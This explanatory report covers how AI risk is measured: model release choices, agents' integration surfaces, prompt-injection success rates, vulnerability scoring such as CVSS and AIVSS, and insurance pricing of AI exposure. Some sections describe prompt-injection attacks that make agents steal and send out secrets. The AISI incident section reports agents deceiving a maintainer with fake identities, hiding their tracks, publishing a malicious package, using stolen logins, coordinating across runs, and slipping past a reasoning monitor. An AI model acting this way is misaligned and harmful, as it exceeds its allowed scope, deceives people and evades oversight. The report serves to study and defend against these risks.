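| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot met its aim, because DeepSeek's model is also open and scored higher. But the decision probably prevented little misuse, since anyone who wants the missing ability can get much of it from DeepSeek. If the scores were success rates per attempt, the cuts would raise the cost of a success by about 12%, and prices falling 13-fold a year would cancel that increase in 16 days. The decision may have prevented more misuse than this suggests, because the tasks the model can no longer solve may be the most dangerous ones. However, the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

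Removing training material may work better in other fields. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which it greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological threats and held up well against retraining. They consider it an open question whether this can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Moonshot also built Kimi K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, and leaving material out of that later training doesn't erase what K3 had already learned.

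Developers can also delay the release of the weights. Z.AI first gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While a model is available only through the developer's API, the developer can count queries and measure failure rates on real traffic. Those figures will probably understate later misuse, because people who plan to misuse the model can wait for the weights. A careful release also doesn't make a model harmless, since GLM-5.3 produced Firefox exploits for $1,000 each.

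## Connected tools and vulnerability scores

Two services can run the same model with the same failure rate and traffic but do very different amounts of harm. If a chatbot only displays text, someone has to read a bad answer and act on it before anything happens. If it can send emails or change software, a failure may do harm without anyone acting on it.

### What a deployed model can reach

A model's integration surface covers what it can read, what it can change, whose permissions it holds, and whether a person must approve its actions before they take effect. Emails, web pages and shared files may contain text from attackers, and customer records are worth stealing. What the model can change ranges from nothing to a company's live database. An agent logged in as an administrator can do more damage than one logged in as a trainee with the same tools. Approval helps only if the person pays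 attention, and someone who clicks "approve" 200 times a day will probably miss the one bad request.

All four affect how much damage a prompt injection can do. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in something the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Suppose a supplier's manual contains white text on a white page, telling any AI that reads it to find passwords and send them to an outside address. The same model reads the manual in three products and obeys in all of them:

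| | Chat window | Email assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can read | The manual | An inbox and shared files | Code, bug reports and server passwords |
| What it can change | Nothing | Sends and deletes emails | Live software and databases |
| Whose permissions it holds | Nobody's | One employee's | An administrator's |
| Who approves its actions | The user decides what to do with the answer | Nobody | Nobody |
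| Likely harm | A strange summary | A leak of company correspondence | A leak of every customer's records |

The email case is a common concern in software security. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, describes an attack in which a malicious email makes an agent search the inbox and internal files for secrets, reply to the attacker with what it finds, and delete the original email to hide the evidence.

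In a hypothetical case, the injection works 1% of the time in each product. The chat service receives 10,000 poisoned documents a day and each success costs $10, so it has 100 failures and $1,000 of expected losses a day. The email assistant receives 1,000 a day and each success costs $5,000, so it has 10 failures and $50,000 of expected losses. The coding agent receives 10 a day and each success costs $2 million, so it has only one failure every ten days but $200,000 of expected losses a day. The ranking by harm is the reverse of the ranking by failures whenever the damage per success rises faster than the number of attacks falls.

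### How often injections work

Attack success rates also vary by product. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that no adaptive attack succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt, and 78.6% succeeded at least once within 200 attempts. Extra safeguards cut the second figure to 57.1%. Anthropic has released several models since then, and their rates may be lower.

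If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would have given an 86% success rate. The actual rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so some attacks must have been much harder than others.

The number of attempts tested also has to match the number an attacker could make. The single-attempt rate applies to someone who can plant one document, while the rate after the most attempts is more relevant to someone who can email an assistant every hour for a week. A company that publishes only a single-attempt rate therefore leaves out the result that matters most for an agent that accepts email from anyone.

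The coding result is encouraging because coding agents can often do the most damage. But it covers one set of attacks in one environment, and an agent that also browses the web or reads messages from strangers may be more vulnerable. The figures are also attack success rates, so they apply only to attacks, not to every document an agent reads.

### A test with a live internet connection

An agent can also misuse its connections without any attacker. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

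In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team had noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic, and shut down every run within an hour of the alert.

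AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These rates, 21% and 3% of runs, are weak evidence about ordinary use because the filters were off and, in some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

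AISI had given the agents their internet connection, so they didn't break out of their test environment. Without the connection, Mythos 5 could have disregarded its limits in the same way, but it would have had no real maintainer to deceive. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The failure appeared in both settings, but only the live connection put anyone at risk. In its follow-up, AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

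The connection also linked runs that should have been separate. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. If agents can write to a place that other agents read, their failures stop being independent, and the usual formulas for rare failures become unreliable.

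AISI avoided a worse outcome through luck, or at least because the maintainer was careful. In a separate set of tests, a misconfiguration left four Claude models connected to the internet, although they had been told in their instructions that they had no access. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

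Anthropic's search for such incidents also shows how much the choice of denominator matters. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents involving six runs, or one run in 23,500. It found a fourth incident, a single run, while gathering records for an outside review, and then widened the search to 481 million records of all kinds. The wider search found nothing else as serious, so the total was seven runs, or one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, mostly because the wider search added records in which the model had no hacking task or no connection. The first rate is inexact because the original scan missed some tests with internet access, but it is much closer to the risk of letting this kind of test run online.

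Anthropic found that the hacking filters in the finished version of Claude Fable 5, its generally available model, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The filter that checks autonomous actions in the finished version of Claude Code, its coding agent, would have blocked two of them. A newer monitor that reads the model's written reasoning would have missed the PyPI attack, because the monitor also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

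Ranking models by number of users would put Mythos 5 near the bottom of a regulator's list, although a single run of it could reach strangers' computers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic offers the model only by invitation, through a programme for defensive security work, and without the filters that Fable 5 has.

### Counting tasks instead of queries

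The usual count of queries also works badly for agents. A chatbot gives one answer to each message, but an agent asked in one message to fix a bug may call the model again after each file it opens, command it runs and error it gets back. A task can easily involve hundreds of calls.

After the incident, AISI scanned around 40,000 older test transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews, or about 100 messages each. The July runs were much longer. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security software, puts them at more than 212,000 messages in total, or roughly 1,700 per run. Some of those messages would be tool output, so the number of model calls per run is lower, but probably still in the hundreds.

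Agents took unsanctioned actions in 8% of the runs, but in only about one message in 11,000. A company planning to give agents a million similar tasks would need the per-run rate, because multiplying a million by the per-message rate would make its estimate about 900 times too low. Counting each user request as one query would record only 122 queries, even though the agents had thousands of chances to go wrong.

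Steps are also an imperfect unit, because they depend on one another. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity, so treating them as 19 independent failures would exaggerate how often agents go wrong and understate how persistent they are when they do. A sensible compromise is to measure failures per task and separately count the actions that could do serious harm, such as payments, deletions and changes to live software. Two agents that complete the same number of tasks can have very different exposure if one makes ten payments per task and the other makes none.

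### How software security handles context

Security teams face a similar problem with ordinary software. They learn about tens of thousands of new flaws a year and can't fix them all at once, so they need to know which matter most. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, rates each flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high" and those of 9.0 or higher are "critical".

Many organisations treat the score as a measure of risk. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses CVSS but warns in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". It is a measure of severity. The current version, 4.0, has four groups of metrics:

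| Group | What it describes | Who has to fill it in |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The flaw itself, such as how hard it is to exploit and what damage it allows | NVD |
| Threat | Whether attackers are already exploiting it | The user |
| Environmental | How much it matters in a particular organisation | The user |
| Supplemental | Extra information, such as whether it could physically injure someone | The user |

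Most of the context belongs in the environmental metrics. A company can lower the score if a firewall makes the attack harder, or raise it if the system holds medical records. The supplemental metrics don't change the score. Since NVD rates only the base metrics, the score most people see doesn't account for the attackers or the organisation under attack. NVD also assumes the worst when information is missing, so a flaw scored 10 may be catastrophic, or the vendor may have disclosed nothing about it.

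CVSS 4.0 accounts for some of the integration surface. Its base metrics separate damage to the flawed system from damage to "subsequent systems" that attackers can reach through it. For an AI agent, OWASP advises counting everything within reach of the agent's tools and of other agents it works with. But CVSS 4.0 has no metric for how many copies of the flawed software are in use.

How well do base scores predict which flaws attackers will exploit? FIRST, the nonprofit that manages CVSS, also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, or EPSS. This is a statistical model that estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and FIRST updates it daily. In October 2023, FIRST compared the two systems on 139,473 known flaws, of which attackers exploited 3,852 over the following 30 days:

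| Rule | Flaws to fix | Share of exploited flaws fixed | Share of fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a CVSS base score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 82% | 4% |
| Fix everything with an EPSS probability of 10% or more | 3,735 | 63% | 65% |

If flaws had been chosen at random, 2.8% of fixes would have been for exploited flaws, so the CVSS rule was only slightly more efficient than chance. The base score is still somewhat informative, since flaws scoring 7 or more were over three times as likely to be exploited as the rest. But EPSS caught three quarters as many exploited flaws as the CVSS rule with less than a twentieth of the fixes. FIRST was testing its own model and could count only detected attacks, but neither problem is likely to explain a gap this large.

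EPSS looks ahead, so it can give a low probability to a flaw that attackers exploited last year. In 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, or LEV, which looks back. It combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate the chance that attackers have ever exploited it. Leaving aside an adjustment for a final period of less than 30 days, the formula is

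**LEV = 1 − (1 − E₁)(1 − E₂) … (1 − Eₙ)**

where each E is the EPSS probability at the start of one 30-day period. This has the same form as the aggregate risk of a set of queries. If a flaw has an EPSS probability of 5% in each of 12 periods, its LEV is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The calculation treats the periods as independent and inherits any mistakes in EPSS, and when NIST proposed it, it was still looking for partners with data to test it.

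EPSS and LEV are not much help with AI agents yet. They cover only flaws listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and many prompt injections are never listed. They also measure only how likely attacks are, so an organisation would still have to work out the damage.

SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, replaces the score with a decision tree. A security team answers a few questions, such as whether attackers are exploiting the flaw and how important the affected system is, and the answers lead to an action such as "defer" or "immediate". Two organisations can correctly reach different decisions about the same flaw, for example if one runs a hospital and the other runs a blog. The tree also avoids false precision, although someone still has to decide which action each set of answers leads to.

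### A vulnerability score for agents

OWASP has tried to extend CVSS to agents with its Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System, or AIVSS. It released version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and no later version seems to have appeared by early December. The score is

**AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × F/10 × ThM) × M**

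CVSS is the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score. F is the sum of ten ratings of the agent, each 0, 0.5 or 1. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working attack method exists and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 if defences are weak or absent, 0.83 if they are partial and 0.67 if they are strong and tested.

The term 10 − CVSS is how much higher the flaw's score could go, and the agent's abilities add part of that amount. In OWASP's example, a flaw that exposes a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, understand it and email the contents to a competitor.

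OWASP's most striking example is an attacker who slowly steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, without setting off any monitoring. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage is small. The last column gives OWASP's ratings for this case:

| Factor | Rated 0 if | Rated 1 if | This case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | It acts alone in critical systems | 0.5 |
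| Tools | It has none, or can only read | It has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | It takes only structured inputs | Plain-language prompts drive its actions | 1 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad signals drive its decisions | 1 |
| Non-determinism | It always does the same thing | Its behaviour varies, with weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted | 1 |
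| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers past sessions | 1 |
| Identity | It has one fixed account | It can take on other roles | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It belongs to a complex group of agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Its setup is fixed | It can change its tools, or write and run code | 1 |

The ratings add up to F = 6.5. A working method exists, so ThM = 0.97, and there are no proven defences, so M = 1:

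AIVSS = (2.1 + (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97) × 1

= 2.1 + 4.98

**= 7.08, which rounds to 7.1**

The flaw's rating rises from "low" to "high". When the agent's abilities add this much, OWASP recommends changing the deployment instead of concentrating on the flaw, such as by restricting the agent's tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight. This is good advice in general, but restricting the tools would not lower the score here because the tools rating is already 0. Removing the long-term memory and requiring approval for every action would lower F to 5 and the score to 5.9, or "medium".

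The headline result also depends on half a point in one of ten ratings. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because the attacker changes its goals, but OWASP's definition reserves the full point for agents that can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code. Half a point, the rating for agents that can update only their own instructions, would be a closer match. That would make F = 6 and the score 6.7, which is "medium".

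### Testing the formula

The formula is easier to understand after some rearranging. Let g stand for F/10 × ThM. Before any reduction for defences,

CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × g = (1 − g) × CVSS + g × 10

This is a weighted average of the flaw's own score and the maximum score of 10. In the worked example g is 0.63, so the flaw's own score gets only 37% of the weight. Even a flaw with a CVSS score close to zero would get 6.3 in that assistant. In an agent with full marks on all ten factors and a known method of attack, every flaw scores at least 9.7.

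A score that is nearly always high can't help a security team choose what to fix first. In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS puts three flaws in the critical band, three in high, three in medium and one in low. AIVSS puts seven in critical and three in high. Only one pair of flaws changes places, with scores of 9.3 and 9.4, although OWASP says AIVSS scores can significantly reshuffle the order. OWASP also tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so this change shouldn't affect which flaw they fix first.

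The ten factors have equal weight, which is hard to justify. Giving an agent control of a live database adds as much to F as keeping poor logs. The tools rating is 0 for an agent that can only read, but reading can expose the agent to hidden instructions and give it information worth stealing. The context factor may capture some of this risk, but a company could give an agent read access to its entire archive without changing the tools rating.

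Some connections also count twice. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is already 9.4, partly because the agent is connected to internal development tools and an attack could spread to them. The same connections then receive full points under the tools and multi-agent factors. This has little effect in the example because 9.4 is already close to the maximum, but it would have a larger effect on a flaw with a mid-range score.

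Suppose the injection in the poisoned manual has a CVSS score of 5 in each of the three products that read it. On a plausible reading of OWASP's definitions, F is about 2.5 for the chat window, 5 for the email assistant and 8 for the coding agent. With ThM at 0.97 and no defences, the AIVSS scores are 6.2, 7.4 and 8.9. The scores are useful for ranking the products, but they don't reflect how much the harm differs. In the earlier example, a successful injection did 200,000 times as much damage in the coding agent as in the chat window. The email assistant and the coding agent also fall in the same severity band. AIVSS therefore can't replace hₖ, the mean harm per failure, in the formula for expected harm.

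OWASP describes its scores as ordinal, meaning that the step from 5 to 6 needn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. It therefore tells users never to average scores from different flaws. Yet its formula subtracts one such score from 10, multiplies the result and adds it back, which amounts to averaging. OWASP says that the decimals reflect only the calculation and that users should go by the bands, but the bands are based on the same calculated scores. Flaws scored 6.8 and 7.2 fall in different bands, a difference OWASP says users should act on, while OWASP treats flaws scored 7.1 and 8.9 as equivalent. In its own examples, the 7.1 is an assistant that gives inaccurate answers and the 8.9 is an agent that leaks internal company data.

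The term for defences has a larger effect. Strong defences multiply the score by 0.67, so a 10 becomes 6.7 and nothing with strong defences can rank above "medium". In one of OWASP's examples, an agent shuts down a city's water supply after receiving false data. Strong defences would lower its score from 9.2 to 6.1. That may be reasonable if the defences almost never fail, but a regulator would probably still want to know about the vulnerability.

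The same number, 0.67, understates the benefit of excellent defences. A safeguard that makes an attack 10,000 times less likely to succeed gets the same one-third reduction as any other strong defence. OWASP chose 0.67 because it believes no defence can remove all the risk of an agent, and it assumes defences are weak unless the assessor can show otherwise. Both are sensible precautions, but neither implies a particular number. OWASP calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work.

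OWASP has already changed other constants. In version 0.5, it suggested a threat multiplier of 0.91 for an attack that nobody had carried out, and in version 0.8 it lowered that to 0.5. In the worked example, the lower multiplier gives a score of 4.7 instead of 7.1. OWASP keeps the multiplier for a demonstrated attack close to 1 because prompt injections are usually in plain language, and because attackers can use AI to turn a description of a flaw into a working attack. The cheap Firefox exploits from GLM-5.3 support the second reason.

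Version 0.5 also had a different formula:

**AIVSS = (CVSS + F)/2 × ThM**

This formula takes a plain average of the flaw's score and the agent's score. OWASP said it chose equal weights deliberately, because the flaw and its setting matter equally and a simple formula is easier to check than one with complicated weights. The numbers from the worked example give (2.1 + 6.5)/2 × 0.97, or 4.2. The ten factors were slightly different in that version, but the comparison shows that the choice of formula can change the same flaw's rating from "high" to "medium".

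The old formula had a serious defect because it could lower a flaw's score when the flaw was in an agent. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 would get only 5.8 in a simple agent with F = 2. Version 0.8 fixes this by letting the agent's abilities only raise the score. Neither formula has yet had a test like the one FIRST ran on CVSS and EPSS, so nobody knows whether a flaw with a score of 9 is more likely to lead to harm than one with a score of 7.

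### The missing count of installations

AIVSS has no term for the number of users or installations, so a flaw in an agent that one small firm built for itself gets the same score as an identical flaw in an agent that runs in a million companies. OWASP designed the system mainly for organisations assessing their own agents, and it describes the score as one of many inputs to their decisions. The omission is reasonable for that purpose, because a bank can decide whether to switch off its agent without knowing how many other banks have the same one. But software vendors and regulators need to know how widely an agent is used.

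An older version of CVSS had something like the missing term. Version 2 included "target distribution", the share of an organisation's systems that had the flaw. Its formula for adjusting a score to an organisation was

(score + (10 − score) × collateral damage) × target distribution

This has the same form as AIVSS, with target distribution in place of M. Target distribution only covered one organisation, and later versions of CVSS dropped it. Adding a similar multiplier to AIVSS would be a mistake, because multiplying an ordinal score by a number of installations gives a meaningless result. It would be better to report the score and the number of installations separately. If two flaws are both rated "high" but one affects 50 installations and the other 5 million, a regulator can see which to look at first without another formula.

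OWASP is also working on a decision tree to use alongside the score. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, has an unfinished draft, *AIVSS*, with three questions. The first is whether attackers are exploiting the flaw. The second is whether the agent is a "copilot" under close human control, a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, or a "prime mover" that can direct other systems. The third is how far the damage could spread, from a single user's data to public safety.

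If a method for the poisoned-manual attack is public, then under the tree the owner of the chat window should fix the vulnerability on the normal schedule. The owner of the email assistant should act sooner if the shared files are important to the business. The owner of the coding agent should act immediately if the agent counts as a prime mover, but can take a little longer if it is only a specialist. These answers are sensible and rest on facts about the integration surface that an owner can check. However, CERT/CC includes no question about how many organisations run the same agent, so a million owners could each correctly conclude that their own copy can wait.

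## How insurers measure exposure

An insurer that covers thousands of agent owners has to pay for all of their losses, not just those from a single agent. Insurers therefore have to measure their exposure, and they lose money if they measure it badly.

### Pricing by the unit

An insurer first chooses an exposure unit, which is the quantity it charges for. Car insurers traditionally use the car-year (one car covered for one year), insurers of workplace injuries use payroll, and insurers of a firm's general liability often use revenue. The insurer then estimates how many claims each unit will produce and what the average claim will cost:

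**expected loss = units × claims per unit × cost per claim**

Insurers use the formula for expected harm, with money in place of harm. Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 2 million customer requests a year, one request in 100,000 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $3,000. The insurer should expect 20 claims a year, costing $60,000 in total. If 30% of the premium covers running costs and profit, the premium is $60,000/0.7, or about $85,700, which is about 4.3 cents a request.

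A good unit of exposure rises in proportion to expected loss, is cheap for the insurer to verify, and is hard for the customer to understate. Payroll meets all three criteria fairly well, since more paid work usually means more injuries and firms already report payroll to the tax authorities. Miles driven would predict crashes better than car-years do, but for a long time insurers had no cheap way to verify mileage.

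None of the obvious units for AI does well on everything:

| Unit | Does expected loss rise with it? | Can the insurer check it? | Can the customer understate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Roughly, for a chatbot that only gives answers | Yes, from the model provider's bills | Yes, by running some on an open-weight model |
| Agent actions | Yes, if only consequential actions count | From logs, which the customer often keeps | Yes, by bundling many changes into one action |
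| Value of transactions | Yes for payment errors, no for defamation or leaks | Yes, from financial records | Not easily |
| Users | Poorly, because some use it far more than others | From account records | Yes, by sharing accounts |
| Revenue | Poorly | Yes, from audited accounts | Not easily |

Insurers usually measure exposure by revenue or company size, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Trout and colleagues call these measures crude, because a firm that occasionally summarises documents with AI can have the same revenue as one that runs many AI customer-service agents. They would rather count API calls or tokens.

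Suppose a second retailer has the same revenue as the first, but its agent handles only 100,000 requests a year. Its expected loss is $3,000. An insurer that prices by revenue would charge each firm $45,000, which together covers their combined expected loss and the 30% for costs and profit. The second retailer would pay 15 times its expected loss and would probably leave. The insurer would then have $45,000 in premiums and $60,000 in expected claims. Insurers call this adverse selection, and pricing by a unit closer to actual use reduces it.

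Insurers that price by the token, though, could charge customers extra for being careful, because a model that checks its work before answering uses more tokens. For agents, it would probably be better to combine two units, such as the value of payments for payment errors and the number of completed tasks for everything else.

### From test results to a premium

Trout and colleagues propose a fuller formula:

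**premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)**

The system term adjusts for features such as autonomy and safeguards, and the sector term raises the price where mistakes cost more, as in finance. The accumulation term covers losses that affect many customers at once. The formula is rough and has no separate term for the insurer's running costs.

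Insurers would estimate the probability of a failure from tests of the customer's own system under the conditions it will face in use. They would use attacks by professional testers to estimate how bad a failure could get. Keeping the two separate makes sense because it avoids multiplying an attack success rate by ordinary traffic. Insurers could also estimate the probability from a deployment simulation, if the simulated traffic resembled the customer's.

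The formula can count safeguards twice. If the insurer tests the system with its safeguards on, the measured failure rate already includes their benefit, and a discount in the system term would count that benefit again. The discounts could be large, since Trout and colleagues note that cyber insurers give up to 25% off for excellent security and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% after engineering inspections.

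*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) also proposes that insurers price by exposure instead of mainly by revenue. An insurer would first list what the AI is for, how many people use it, how many transactions it handles, and what it has permission to change. It would then assess the customer's controls, work through a library of possible losses, take cost estimates from older kinds of insurance, and identify which suppliers its customers share.

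Autonomy is one of the main variables in this framework because it affects both the number of claims and their cost. But Zhu doesn't give rates for any of the variables, so two insurers could follow the framework and quote very different prices.

### When a track record becomes useful

Suppose the first retailer has 30 claims in its first year instead of the expected 20. It may have been unlucky, or its agent may be worse than most. Insurers handle this with credibility weighting, which blends the customer's own record with the record of similar customers:

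**estimate = Z × own record + (1 − Z) × record of similar customers**

Z runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much data the customer has. One traditional rule sets Z to 1 when the number of claims has a 90% chance of falling within 5% of its expected value. If the insurer expects n independent claims, the standard deviation is about √n, and 90% of results fall within 1.645√n of n. Setting 1.645√n equal to 0.05n gives n ≈ 1,082. For smaller records, the rule uses

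**Z = √(n/1,082)**

With 20 expected claims, Z is 0.14 and the new estimate is 0.14 × 30 + 0.86 × 20, or about 21.4 claims a year. The bad year raises the retailer's premium by only about 7%. The retailer's own record would get full weight only after 54 years.

If the retailer changes models after six months, only ten of the expected claims relate to the new model, and Z falls to 0.10. The other 90% of the weight goes to the combined record of similar customers, who have probably changed models too. The rule for Z accounts for noise but ignores the age of the data, so most of the weight may go to a record that is large enough to remove most of the noise but relates to models nobody uses any more.

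Trout and colleagues conclude that conventional actuarial methods will always lag behind AI, because the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. Zhu adds that by the time insurers have enough claims to use those methods, the market's habits may already be hard to change. Both want insurers to set prices before they have a long claims record.

According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s despite having little data, partly because they employed engineers and inspected plants. But a reactor keeps the same basic design for decades, so an inspection stays useful for much longer than a test of a current AI model.

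There is still very little claims data for AI. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found no published claims history for any of the specialist AI policies it studied. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which businesses that deploy AI barely appear, even though many of the new policies are for those businesses.

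Public incidents are an imperfect substitute for claims data. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public incidents. It found none caused by model drift, the slow decline in a model's performance as the world changes, although seven insurance products are advertised as covering it. Only three are advertised as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. Drift may still be costing companies money, since a gradual decline in accuracy seldom makes the news.

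### Ten thousand customers of one model

So far we have assumed that claims are independent, so the expected loss has been enough to set a price. Accumulation is when many losses arise at once from a single cause. It can ruin even an insurer that has estimated its expected loss perfectly.

Suppose three insurers have 10,000 customers each, and every loss costs $100,000:

| | Independent | Partly shared | Fully shared |
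|---|---|---|---|
| Each customer's own chance of a loss | 1% | 0.9% | None |
| Customers hit by a model fault with a 1% yearly chance | None | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Typical year | About $10 million | About $9 million | Nothing |
| One-in-200 bad year | About $13 million | About $109 million | $1 billion |

The shared fault accounts for only a tenth of the second insurer's expected loss, but that insurer's bad year costs more than eight times as much as the first insurer's. The third insurer will probably go decades without a claim, and may conclude that its customers are unusually safe.

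An insurer has to keep enough money to survive a bad year, and its investors want a return on that money. If each insurer prepares for the one-in-200 year and pays investors 10% annually on everything above the expected loss, the first has to charge each customer about $30 on top of the expected loss of $1,000, the second $990 and the third $9,900. The accumulation term in Trout and colleagues' formula would be 1.03, 1.99 and 10.9 for the three insurers. A large insurer that also covers hurricanes and car crashes could charge less, because those are unlikely to happen in the same year as the model fault.

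Adding customers reduces an insurer's relative risk only when their losses are independent. With 10,000 independent customers, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is about 10% of the expected loss, and with a million it is about 1%. When shared causes make losses correlated, the correction for clustered test prompts, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies with customers in place of prompts. With a correlation ρ of only 0.01, the standard deviation is near 100% of the expected loss for both 10,000 customers and a million.

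### Where shared losses could come from

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply over 80% of the enterprise market for models, according to Trout and colleagues. A flaw in one of their models could quickly reach every product built on it.

This risk is lower because each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most developers of AI products keep a backup from another company. But a backup is mainly useful when the first model visibly stops working. Trout and colleagues note elsewhere that a failing agent may appear to work normally while it makes plausible mistakes, and nobody switches to the backup until someone notices the mistakes.

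Customers of different models can also suffer losses together. Three cloud companies provide about 60% of the computing services that agents run on. Some attacks work on nearly every model. A court ruling could make thousands of firms liable for something they had all been doing. Agents from different companies may set off chain reactions, like the trading programs that cause sudden stock market crashes. An insurer that limits how many of its customers use each model would still be exposed to all of these risks.

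Leung and colleagues consider reliance on a few models the only truly new problem for AI insurance. They judge risks by whether losses are random, possible to estimate, independent, limited in size, affordable to cover, and free of deliberate wrongdoing by the customer. A fault in a shared model mainly fails the tests of independence and affordability. They add that a model update that causes mistakes may lack the obvious external trigger and measurable strength of a hurricane.

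John Doyle and Nick Studer of Marsh, a large insurance broker, are less sure that AI has created a new kind of risk. In Saini (2026), *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Studer describes most AI risks as versions of familiar ones or as gaps in existing products, but accepts that AI may also bring something unique. Cyber insurers have modelled the failure of a shared cloud company for years, which supports this view. A faulty model is still harder to insure than a cloud outage, because an outage has a clear beginning and end.

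Leung and colleagues compare six ways to reduce or share losses from AI. AI companies already cover customers for some copyright claims, and customers can spread their work across several models. Firms in one industry could pool their losses, and so could insurers. Governments could cover the largest losses, as the US government does for terrorism. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which lose value when a specified disaster happens, but these don't yet exist for AI because nobody has agreed on what would count as the disaster. Downtime would be a poor measure, because a model could be offline for a day without causing many insured losses, or cause many in a year with no outages.

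### What insurers are selling and refusing

Many existing policies may cover AI losses by accident because they don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents came from this "silent" coverage, which nobody had priced. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if firms bought separate policies. But the basic problem isn't in dispute, and insurers had the same problem with hacking about twenty years ago.

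Some insurers are excluding AI risks from coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for US insurers, introduced optional wording that removes generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest version, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the definition of generative AI includes any system trained on data that can create text, images, audio, video or code.

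An exclusion like this applies regardless of exposure. A firm that asks a chatbot one question a month loses the same coverage as a firm whose agents answer a million customers a day. A lawyer in Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, says more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use the new wording, though they wouldn't have to use it if approved. Doyle warns that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and notes very few claims so far.

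Some insurers are entering the AI market while others withdraw, which Allen (2026) calls a retreat in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found a public position on 461 of the combinations. About 53% of these positions were claims to cover the threat, 28% were unclear and 20% were exclusions. The 53% is an upper bound because it is based partly on marketing, and a policy may pay for less than its advertising suggests.

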